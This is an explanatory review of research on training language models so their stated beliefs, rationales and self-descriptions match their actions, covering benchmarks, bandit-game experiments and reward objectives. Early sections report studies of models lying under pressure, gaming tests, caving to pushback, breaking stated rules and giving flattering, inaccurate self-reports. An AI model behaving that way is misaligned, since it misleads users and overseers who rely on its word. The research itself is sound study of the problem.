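# Training methods that bring language models' statements and actions into agreement

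## Statements, actions and the gap that training tries to close

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can state a principle and then make a choice that contradicts it. For example, a model may say, when asked for its opinion, that all children should complete their education before they enter the workforce, but may steer a struggling student toward skills training and an early job when asked to play a high-school counsellor. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* to illustrate a mismatch that they measured across 1,225 items.

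A *statement* is what a model says about the world, a choice or itself, including any reasoning it writes before answering. An *action* is what the model does when it must choose, answer or respond to a request, rather than describe what it would do. Several research groups now train models specifically to make the two agree.

### Why agreement bears on belief

We can infer an animal's beliefs only from its actions, such as where a dog digs for a buried bone. People also talk, and what they say is evidence of what they believe largely because it fits what they do. If someone says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, listeners have a reason to doubt what they said.

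One reason to distrust a language model's statements is that it learned to talk from text by people, who have beliefs and report them, and from text about AI assistants. It could write "I would not lie under pressure" because similar sentences are common in its training data, whether or not it behaves that way. The obvious test is to compare its statements with its actions, and on some philosophical accounts, belief consists mostly of a good fit between the two.

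*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides evidence for the imitation worry. The study used nine evaluations of behaviour such as caving to pushback, gaming a test and lying under pressure to measure how often models from six labs did these things in different situations. It also asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at r = 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But with the same questions in view, their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28), and the average of *other* models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35).

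The one effect of naming the model as the subject was that models flattered themselves. Where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 0.15 lower than the rate they gave for a generic agent. On some of the nine evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little model-specific behavior to report, so a null result there means little. But on tasks in which an agent must follow a stated policy, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports failed there too.

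Models' statements about particular cases agree much better with their actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment went. They used sixteen separate prompts for each case, three to elicit the probability of the event and thirteen to elicit a decision, such as whether to order a test or take a bet at given odds. They then fitted a statistical model that explains all sixteen responses to a case by a single hidden number, interpreted as the language model's degree of belief.

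This worked well for highly capable models. Inferring the hidden number from one kind of response let the researchers rank the other kind correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models did considerably worse. The tests covered only one-step decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, which is a favorable setting, but the result rules out any blanket claim that models' statements and actions are unrelated. A capable model's estimate about a patient is a good guide to what it will do about that patient, though its description of its own character predicts very little.

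### Three pairs that training can align

A statement and an action are closest when both appear in a single output. A *rationale*, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before or with its action. A model playing a game may work out that the left door is better and then open the one on the right. Researchers call this failure to act on correct reasoning the *knowing-doing gap*.

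The gap between what a model says and what it does is easy to mismeasure. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), software that searched agents' free text for a conclusion found that it clashed with the action in 26.4% of decisions for the model Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. When the agents had to put their decision inside an explicit tag, the clashes fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent gap came from the parser. These agents nearly always carried out the decision they announced, so any fault in their rationales has to lie earlier, between the reasoning and the announcement. Even a rationale that matches the action perfectly may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what determines the action.

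A model's answers can also conflict with its own judgements about which answers are correct. The model acts as a *generator* when it produces an answer and as a *validator* when it judges whether a given answer is correct. For example, it might name Canberra as the capital of Australia and then, shown that answer in a fresh prompt, mark it wrong. Here the judgement is the statement and the answer is the action.

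Self-description and behaviour are further apart. A *self-description* is a model's general account of how it behaves on a class of inputs, for instance that it never changes a correct answer because a user objects. The behaviour occurs in other conversations, across many inputs, and those conversations may contain nothing to remind the model of what it said. Blandfort and Pawar tested this pair, which matters most to anyone who hopes to rely on a model's self-description instead of testing the model.

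A model reaches *trivial agreement* between its statements and actions when vague statements or uniform behaviour earn it a good score but an observer learns nothing. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models rated their commitment to a rule as strong or absolute in every run, but under pressure they broke it in 2.9% of runs (Gemma), 5.5% (DeepSeek) and 6.2% (GLM). These ratings were accurate most of the time but didn't help predict which runs would fail.

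### How training changes a model

A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) to each possible output y given an input x, and it generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Training adjusts θ, first through pretraining on a very large body of text and then through the methods below.

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses a set D of example inputs, each with an output that the trainers want, and raises the probability of those outputs:

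$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The model learns to imitate the examples, whatever they contain.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no example outputs. The model writes its own output ŷ, a reward function r gives it a numerical score, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward might come from a program that checks a sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it usually comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

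A model that pursues reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Trainers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the original, or reference, model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\hat{y})\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of log p<sub>θ</sub>(ŷ | x) − log p<sub>ref</sub>(ŷ | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. A large β keeps the trained model close to where it started.

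*Preference optimisation* learns from pairs. Each training item holds an input, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, and because both ratios refer back to the reference model, the penalty for drift comes built in. DPO needs no separate reward network.

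### An objective for agreement

In their usual form these methods grade the response to one input at a time. The opinion question and the counsellor's dilemma would be separate entries in a dataset, and no term in the objective depends on whether the two answers fit together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, trace a range of familiar failures to this feature, among them flattery of users and contradictory factual claims. They propose to score outputs jointly. Take two related inputs x₁ and x₂, let the model produce y₁ and y₂, and apply a *consistency function* φ that is high when the outputs agree in the required way. The training objective is then

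$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\,y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\; y_2\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_2)}\left[\varphi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\right]$$

In the schooling example, x₁ is the opinion question and x₂ is the counsellor's dilemma. The score φ is 0 if the two choices match and −1 if they clash. A model whose choices match on three quarters of such pairs has an expected score of −0.25, and training pushes that score toward 0.

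Nothing in this φ favours either opinion about schooling. A model that thinks children may leave early, and counsels accordingly, scores as well as one that holds the opposite view and acts on it. This is convenient, since trainers can often compute φ without knowing the right answer, by comparing strings, running a program or asking a language model to judge. The same indifference lets bad solutions through. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it never commits itself to anything it could contradict. Their remedy is to keep an ordinary objective 𝓛(θ), such as supervised fine-tuning or the penalty for drift, and add consistency to it:

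$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\right]$$

The weight λ sets how much of the ordinary objective the trainers will give up for a unit of agreement.

One could object that this only moves the difficulty to writing a good φ and finding suitable pairs of inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a clash between two answers is usually much easier than producing consistent answers. That seems right for the schooling example. It is less obvious for a self-description that covers thousands of conversations, because someone has to decide which conversations to sample and what would count as a breach.

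The objective also does not specify whether to change the model's statements or its actions. Trainers can keep the behaviour fixed and train the model to describe it accurately, so that a model that gives in to pushback learns to say that it does. Or they can keep the statement fixed and train the behaviour to match, so that a model that claims to resist pushback learns to resist it. The second approach improves the model's behaviour only if the statement describes good behaviour.

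Researchers can also train both statements and actions. Pres and colleagues describe using φ as a reward for all the outputs at once, which they compare to a cooperative game with a separate player for each input. They also describe a variant that alternates between the two sides, updating one while holding the other fixed. When both sides can change, they can agree without being useful, so training depends more on the ordinary objective to keep them useful. The most common method in practice is simpler. Researchers sample candidate outputs, keep those that satisfy φ and fine-tune the model on them.

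### What ordinary training leaves undone

Such training is needed because a model trained to voice sensible opinions and make sensible choices may still make choices that don't match its opinions. Several studies from 2025 found that this happened often, in models that are now one or more generations old.

The most direct of these is the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built, the Words and Deeds Consistency Test. Each item pairs a "word" question, which asks for a view outright, with a "deed" question, which describes a situation and asks what the model will do. Option A in one corresponds to option A in the other. The items cover four domains:

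- opinions (509 items), such as whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate;
- non-ethical values (115), such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life;
- ethical values (500), from a dataset of everyday moral principles;
- theory (101), from a macroeconomics textbook.

The theory items show most clearly how a model's words and deeds can differ. In one, the word question is whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods. The deed question is how much to count in GDP when a car sells for $20,000 and contains tyres and a CD player that the carmaker bought from other firms for $900. A model can get the definition right and still add the $900. GPT-4 wrote the situations for the other domains, and two graduate students checked the deed questions and rewrote about 15% of them.

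The consistency score is the share of items on which the two answers match, and random answers would score 0.50. Of twelve models, GPT-4-Turbo scored highest at 0.76, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.66. Ten of the twelve gave mismatched answers on more than 30% of items. For the ten models other than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Xu and colleagues could compare a pretrained model with a further-trained version, which had undergone either instruction tuning alone (Mistral) or instruction tuning plus reinforcement learning from human feedback.

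| Model | Consistency, pretrained | Consistency, after further training | Probability consistency, pretrained | Probability consistency, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

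The right-hand columns compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in the two questions, instead of its final picks. These scores fall in every row, and Xu and colleagues conclude that further training makes the inconsistency worse, probably because it shapes words and deeds independently. The table supports a weaker claim, that ordinary training gave these models firmer answers but did not reliably make the answers match. A pretrained model that puts half its probability on each option, in both questions, gets a perfect probability score without having any view. Once training makes it decisive, its two answers can disagree. On the final picks, agreement rose in three of the five pairs and fell in two.

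The "deeds" are also multiple-choice answers about imagined scenes, so they are closer to statements than real actions would be. The same is true of the actions in the widest survey of the problem, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which compared stated values with chosen actions for 56 values across 12 countries and 11 social topics, using 14,784 generated actions. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. The measure is harsh, since GPT-4o-mini's stated value and chosen action conflicted in only 15.48% of cases.

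Personality questionnaires show the effect of training more clearly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on the standard inventory of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and a questionnaire on self-regulation. Instruction tuning reduced the variability of the self-reports by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation. It also made the traits correlate much as they do in people, with self-regulation higher when conscientiousness was higher and lower when neuroticism was higher. The questionnaires alone would suggest that training had given these models consistent personalities.

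Han and colleagues then tested twelve instruction-tuned models on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations, how well confidence tracked accuracy, how well that confidence held up on review, and whether a model dropped its answer to a moral dilemma once a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64% of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance.

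Prompting a model to adopt a personality widened the gap between its statements and its actions. A regression could identify which runs had an "agreeable" persona from the questionnaire answers (coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001), but not from how often the model gave way to the user (0.03, p = 0.67).

The study relied on broad traits, which predict particular acts poorly even in people, where correlations rarely exceed 0.20. It would also count a model as failing if its reports tracked its behaviour in a non-human pattern. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, addressed this weakness by replacing the trait questions with questions about the specific behaviour to come, such as how carefully the model intended to play a particular card game. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, reports and behaviour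 on three of the four tasks correlated at 0.40 on average, about the human level, while the Big Five traits still predicted nothing.

In the same conversation, though, a model can read its earlier answers and continue in line with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a fresh conversation, the link between statements and actions broke down for most models. It held for stereotyped associations, which training seems to have fixed in place, and partly for honesty about confidence, but it disappeared for giving way to users. So some of the gap in *The Personality Illusion* came from asking the wrong questions, and some of it is real and appears when the model can no longer see its earlier statement.

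Xu and colleagues directly tested whether training on words carries over to deeds and vice versa, which none of these comparisons does. They used the opinion and non-ethical value items, which have no correct answers, and trained models to reverse their original choices on either the word questions alone or the deed questions alone. The models went through four rounds of supervised fine-tuning and then four of DPO, in which the option a model had originally picked was the rejected output and its opposite was the preferred one. This material was mixed with general instruction data at a ratio of one to nine.

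The answers that training targeted changed readily, but their partner answers changed much less. A substantial share of the partner answers that did change moved in the wrong direction. For example, a model might learn to say that children should co-operate but become more inclined to organise a competition. Changes that occurred early in each training phase carried over to the partner answers better than later ones.

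Xu and colleagues infer that the knowledge behind a model's statements and the knowledge behind its actions do not occupy a single shared space, but behaviour alone can't establish that. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on multiple-choice items taught these models, most of them with six or seven billion parameters, the answers to those items and little else. Either way, correcting what the models said did not reliably correct what they did, or vice versa.

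Asking the models to write down the belief behind a choice before making it barely improved their consistency scores. GPT-4's score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, while ChatGLM3-6B's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. More varied training data helped more. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.71 when each question was repeated four times during training, 0.74 with four paraphrases of each question, and 0.86 with four generated sets of new items in which words and deeds matched. Two weaker models gained less from the new items, with ChatGLM3-6B reaching 0.69 and Llama-2-7B-Chat 0.63. Although the new items contained matching answers, the training objective did not reward the match itself.

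## Reinforcement learning on task reward and the knowing-doing gap

A model that works out the best move and then plays a different one loses points, so rewarding it for its score in the task might teach it to act on its reasoning without any separate reward for agreement. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the knowing-doing gap in a simple game, trained language models on the game's payouts, and concluded that the training had narrowed the gap. The models did play better afterwards, but it is much less certain that the gap narrowed, because the researchers never measured it in a trained model.

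### The bandit and the upper-confidence-bound rule

A *multi-armed bandit* is a game of repeated choice, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In this version, the model chooses from a row of coloured buttons. Each button has a fixed average payout, unknown to the model, and each press pays that average plus random noise. The model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It may never find a better button if it settles on the best one so far, but it wastes presses on bad buttons if it keeps experimenting. *Regret* is the difference between the average payout of the best button and that of the button the model pressed, summed over all presses.

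The *upper-confidence-bound rule* (UCB) is a standard way to balance the two risks. Before press t it gives each button a the value

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{r}_t(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where r̄<sub>t</sub>(a) is the button's average payout so far, N<sub>t</sub>(a) is the number of times the player has pressed it, and α is a constant. The player presses the button with the highest value. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a button collects presses and slowly grows while the player neglects it. A button that nobody has pressed has N = 0 and an infinite value, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

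### Scoring what the model knows and does

Schmied and colleagues gave this task to Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, without training it on bandits first. At every step, the model had to write down the UCB rule, compute a value for each button and press one. It played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, a total of 3,200 decisions.

To score "knowing", they recomputed the true values and counted a rationale as correct if the model's highest-valued button was the right one. Small arithmetical errors did not matter. To score "doing", they called a press optimal if the button had the highest UCB value of all, greedy if it had the highest value among the buttons tried so far, and other if it was neither. A press that met both of the first two definitions counted as optimal. The conference version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), gives these results as percentages of all decisions:

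| | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect rationale | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The paper reports that 87% of rationales were correct, but that even with a correct rationale the model chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the optimal one 21% of the time. Its introduction gives the greedy figure as 64% instead. Both figures count the same greedy choices, but 58.1% is their share of all decisions, while 64% is their share of the decisions with a correct rationale, which make up 90.3% of the total. Optimal choices make up 24% of the decisions with a correct rationale. The share of correct rationales is 87% in the main text, 89% in the appendix and 90.3% when the table's cells are added up, but these differences are too small to affect the argument.

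The definitions of "greedy" and "optimal" matter more to what the 58% shows. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best one available, so pressing it counts as optimal rather than greedy. Every greedy press in the table therefore happened while at least one button was still untried. The 58% shows one specific error, failing to try new buttons, rather than a general inability to act on reasoning. A model that settles on a favourite at step 10 can repeat that error forty times in a single game.

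"Knowing" was also easy at those steps. An untried button has infinite value, so the rationale was correct as long as it ranked an untried button first, even if the model miscalculated the other buttons' values. At least 65% of the decisions were of this kind.

In preliminary tests, Schmied and colleagues explicitly told the model that infinite values beat all others and that it should always prefer them, but the findings stayed similar. The problem is not limited to Gemma2. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used simple statistical models to read estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Acting optimally on those estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. However, "knowing" in this study means that an outside observer can decode the information, and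 the model may never have stated it.

### A rationale that contradicts itself

Schmied and colleagues illustrate the gap with one response. The model has pressed blue four times and green seven times. It writes the rule correctly, then gives blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47. (Its own formula gives 1.59 and 1.62, so the values are wrong but the order is right.) It gives the remaining buttons a count of zero and a value of infinity, with a note that it will explore them later. Then it writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. In a closing explanation, it adds that the untried buttons are high priorities but that green's value is high enough for another try.

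This counts as a correct rationale followed by a greedy press, but whether the model's action contradicts its statement depends on which part of the response is the statement. If it is the calculation, the action contradicts it. If it is the claim that green has the highest value, the action matches it, but the claim is false by the model's own figures. The note about exploring later makes the case even harder to judge, since a player can know that new buttons are worth trying and still put it off.

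In this response, the inconsistency is within the rationale, between the infinite values and the sentence that names green. The model then presses green, as announced. This fits the finding of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* that agents nearly always carry out the decision they announce. Schmied and colleagues did not count how many of the other greedy presses followed an announcement of the same button, so it is unclear whether this example is typical. If it is, rewarding the model for pressing the announced button would change nothing, because it already does that. Training would have to correct the step from the calculation to the announcement.

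*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found evidence that a model's actions can depend heavily on its written reasoning. It tested agents on pairs of histories that differed in which file was locked, and in one condition the lock changed partway through. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the file that was now locked in 17 pairs and the file that was now unlocked in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When that reasoning was replaced with text written for the opposite version of the history, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4, so the supplied reasoning largely determined the action even when it was wrong for the situation.

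### Training on the game's payouts

Schmied and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At each step, the model received its instructions and the history of earlier presses and payouts. It then wrote a rationale and an action, together at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program searched the text for an action in a fixed format. If it found one, the reward was the rescaled payout from that button. If it found none, it pressed a button at random and the model received a penalty of −5. No part of the reward depended on the content of the rationale.

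Write c for the input and z for the whole output, rationale and action together. The training objective was

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{p_\theta(z\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(z\mid c)}$$

The *advantage* A is positive when the model earned more reward from this step onwards than a baseline estimate, and negative when it earned less. The ratio ρ compares the probability of z under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes any further gain from raising ρ above 1.2 when A is positive, or from lowering it below 0.8 when A is negative. This keeps a few lucky games from changing the model too much at once. The last term is the usual penalty for drift from the original model, with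 β = 0.05. Training ran for 30,000 updates on bandits from a pool of 512, and the tests used bandits outside that pool.

### What improved

Training lowered regret for both models and brought the 2B model closer to the larger models in its family. In the conference version, Schmied and colleagues acknowledge one exception, a comparison in which the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 presses were too few for the exploration to help.

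The 2B model explored more after training. With ten buttons, the untrained model tried only about 40% of them. Coverage was lower after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. The model also became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history, regardless of payout. When one button appeared up to ten times, the share of presses that copied it fell from 70% to 35%. Copying persisted in histories with many more repetitions, and across the whole range the share fell only from 96% to 67%.

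The 2B model improved most at noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95, a loss in almost every game, to 0.0. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

Two further experiments tested how much good play depends on written reasoning. In the first, Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model on payouts but let it output only an action. It barely reached the level of the untrained model with rationales, so writing something before acting helps reinforcement learning. In the second, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate the UCB rule on 1.6 million decisions. One dataset included the full calculation before each press, and the other contained only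 the press. Both versions achieved regret comparable to the rule's.

The model that learned from presses alone acts almost as well as the rule but states nothing. A trainer who looked only at its regret would see excellent "doing" but could conclude nothing about its relation to "knowing", because the model gave no rationale for its actions to match.

### Did the gap narrow?

Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing-doing gap in the untrained 27B model, but they trained the 2B and 9B models. The April 2025 version of their paper reports no repeat of the measurement after training. In the 2026 conference version, they find similar greediness in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, vary the order of the prompt, run longer games and add a disclaimer that reinforcement learning is not a complete solution. They still claim that training narrows the gap, but they report no measurement of it in a trained model.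 They also explain that they used the 27B model for the original test because the smaller models, which are the ones they trained, struggled to compute the UCB values or to put them in the required format.

The claim that the gap narrowed is inferred from better play, which has other possible explanations. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a study of agents that must respond to hidden changes such as a shift in demand or a failing supplier, points out that an agent can do badly because it misread the situation or because it read it correctly and then acted wrongly. A single measure of lost performance, such as regret, doesn't distinguish between these causes. A trained model might have lower regret because it reasons better, because it acts on its reasoning more often, or because it has picked up a habit of trying more buttons that has little to do with either.

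One result in the original paper shows that performance can improve without a change in how a model's reasoning guides its actions. When Schmied and colleagues forced the models to try every button once at the start, the untrained 27B model came close to the regret of the UCB rule. Under their scoring, this intervention also makes greedy presses impossible after the opening round, because no button is left untried. Most of the measured gap would therefore vanish, even though the model would still use its rationales in the same way.

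Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a small before-and-after comparison in *PaperGuide*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then carrying it out with search tools. Training began with supervised examples, in which each plan summarised the actions that followed, and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward for the actions depended on whether the final answer was correct. The reward for the plan also required a correct answer, and was higher when the model had assigned the plan a higher probability.

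Wang and colleagues then tested the trained model and the original one on a three-armed bandit, in 64 games of 50 steps each. The original model identified the best arm in 13.7% of steps and the trained model in 16.5%. In the steps where they identified the best arm, the original model chose it 41.6% of the time and the trained model 50.3%.

This is a fair held-out test, since the training involved papers and not bandits, and the change is in the direction Schmied and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is weak. A random press hits the best of three arms a third of the time, so even the trained model acted on its correct reasoning only modestly more often than chance. Both models identified the best arm less often than a guesser would, which suggests that many responses contained no usable calculation. The comparison has no error bars, and steps in the same game are not independent. Most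 importantly, the test compares the original model with one that had both supervised training on matching plans and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did not test a model with only one of the two, so reward for outcomes may have contributed little or nothing to the gain.

### Why a reward for outcomes need not produce agreement

There is a simple reason to doubt that task reward closes the gap by itself. Call the rationale r and the action a. The payout R depends on the button and not on the text before it, so the expected reward is

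$$\sum_r\sum_a p(r)\,p(a\mid r)\,R(a) \;=\; \sum_a p(a)\,R(a)$$

The reward depends only on how often the model takes each action overall. Two models that press the same buttons equally often earn the same reward, even if one always presses the button its rationale recommends and the other never does.

A single update can strengthen a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action. If the model calculates that red is best but presses green, and green happens to give a high reward, the update makes the whole response more probable, including both the calculation favouring red and the choice of green after it. Rewards in these bandits are noisy, so this is common.

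The penalty for drift doesn't help. For a given history, the distribution over responses that best trades reward against drift is

$$p^*(r,a) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r,a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

In a longer game, R(a) becomes the total payout the model can expect after pressing a. The formula still holds because the history passed to the next step contains presses and payouts but no rationales. The exponential factor is the same for every rationale that ends in the same action, so it cancels when we condition on the action, leaving p\*(r | a) = p<sub>ref</sub>(r | a). An ideally trained model would press different buttons from the original, but each button would come with the same mix of rationales as before. Real training only approximates this optimum and can change rationales as a side effect, but the objective does not reward a better match between rationale and action.

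Before any training, Gemma2 27B gave a correct rationale with 97% of its optimal presses and 89% of its greedy ones. These figures suggest that the measured gap would shrink if reward moved the model towards optimal presses, because it would then be pressing the button its rationale had usually favoured already, and would grow if reward moved it towards greedy presses.

The result of training on reward depends heavily on which choices earn more, and greedy choices do well in short games. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several programs on five-armed bandits. A program that always chose the arm with the best average, apparently after trying each arm once, earned 0.91 per press over the first 50 presses, the same as the UCB rule. Over 300 presses, the UCB rule was slightly ahead, with 1.04 against 1.01. The rewards in 50-press games therefore give a model little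 evidence that the UCB rule is better.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on these bandits, some with the payouts as reward and some with a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as the UCB rule. Other models learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked UCB calculations. The table below shows how the 7B models did in 64 test games. A greedy press is a press of the arm with the highest average, and the last column counts games in which the player never chose the best arm again after press 50.

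| Player | Average payout, 300 presses | Greedy presses, first 50 | Games that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 78.3% | 1.6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.4% | 7.8% |
| Supervised on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB rule itself | 1.04 | 83.3% | 3.1% |

The percentages in the last column represent at most five games, so the differences there are fragile, but the rise in greedy play is not. Schmied and colleagues had found that training made their model, Gemma2 2B, less greedy. The two results are compatible because the models started out differently. Gemma2 2B was stuck on a few buttons and improved by trying more of them, while untrained Qwen2.5 spread its presses widely and improved by concentrating them. In each case, training moved the model towards behaviour that earned more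 reward than its starting behaviour.

Chen and colleagues did not reward the reasoning and left out the penalty for drift, so the rationales were free to change. The models trained on payouts converged on set phrases, mostly about comparing the averages and picking the highest. Both their reasoning and their choices were now greedy. This would count as progress on a test of agreement, though it came partly from the rationales no longer including any other considerations.

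The model with the reward for matching UCB changed its formula. Early in training it wrote the correct rule and made mistakes in the arithmetic. By the end, 98% of its rationales contained a variant in which the bonus was

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(N_t(a)+1\big)}{N_t(a)}}$$

The variant omits t, the total number of presses. If the model tries an arm once and then drops it, the real rule keeps raising that arm's bonus, from about 1.5C at press 10 to 2.4C at press 300, until the arm is worth another try. Under the variant, the bonus stays at 0.83C for the rest of the game, so one unlucky payout can rule the arm out for good. The variant predicted the model's choices better than the real rule did. When the model departed from the variant, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

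The statement and the action moved closer together because the statement got worse. The scoring that Schmied and colleagues used would partly count this as a loss of "knowing", because it checks the rationale against the true UCB values. A score that only compared the rationale with the button press would count it as an improvement.

Outcome reward doesn't necessarily work against agreement. When a model can't find a good action without writing out the steps, it has to use what it writes, so reward favours actions that depend strongly on the rationale. The poor results of training without rationales and the swapped reasoning in *Computation, Not Memory* both suggest that such dependence is common. But an action can depend on only part of a rationale. In the response where Gemma2 pressed green, it used the finite values it had computed and ignored the infinite ones.

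Teaching the reasoning directly doesn't reliably close the gap either. Chen and colleagues used supervised learning to train models on examples in which the chosen arm always matched the calculation. One model, trained only on arms with rewards of 0 or 1, followed its calculations on familiar inputs. When it met arms with negative rewards, it often miscalculated their values and then chose arms that didn't match its calculations.

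Later methods also ignore whether a model's reasoning matches its actions if they select only on results. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a procedure that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its low-regret games, including the reasoning it wrote while playing them. Even in a low-regret game, the model can recommend one arm in its rationale and then press another, and selection by regret alone would keep these mismatches as training examples. To filter them out, trainers have to check whether the rationale matches the action and include the result in the reward.

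## Rewarding rationales that match the action

Several groups have added a check to the reward that tests whether the rationale matches the action. Many of them train multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. They usually start from evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make a model's rationales less consistent with its answers.

### What outcome reward does to the match

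In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick what a person would do next in first-person videos of everyday activities. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. After training that rewarded correct answers, GPT-4.1 judged that the rationale supported the answer in only 57.9% of cases. In one response, the rationale suggested moving the ball to the golf tee, but the model answered "hit ball with club".

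To correct this, Chen and colleagues added a second model, a slowly updated average of the one being trained. It computes the probability of the answer given the question and the rationale. Among the more accurate responses to a question, those with an above-average probability receive a bonus. The researchers also removed the penalty for drift. Consistency rose to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest test set rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. Removing the penalty alone brought consistency to 70.0%, so the bonus accounts for about half of the gain in consistency. They argue that the penalty applies mostly to the rationale, which is much longer than the answer, so training changes the answer without changing the rationale to match.

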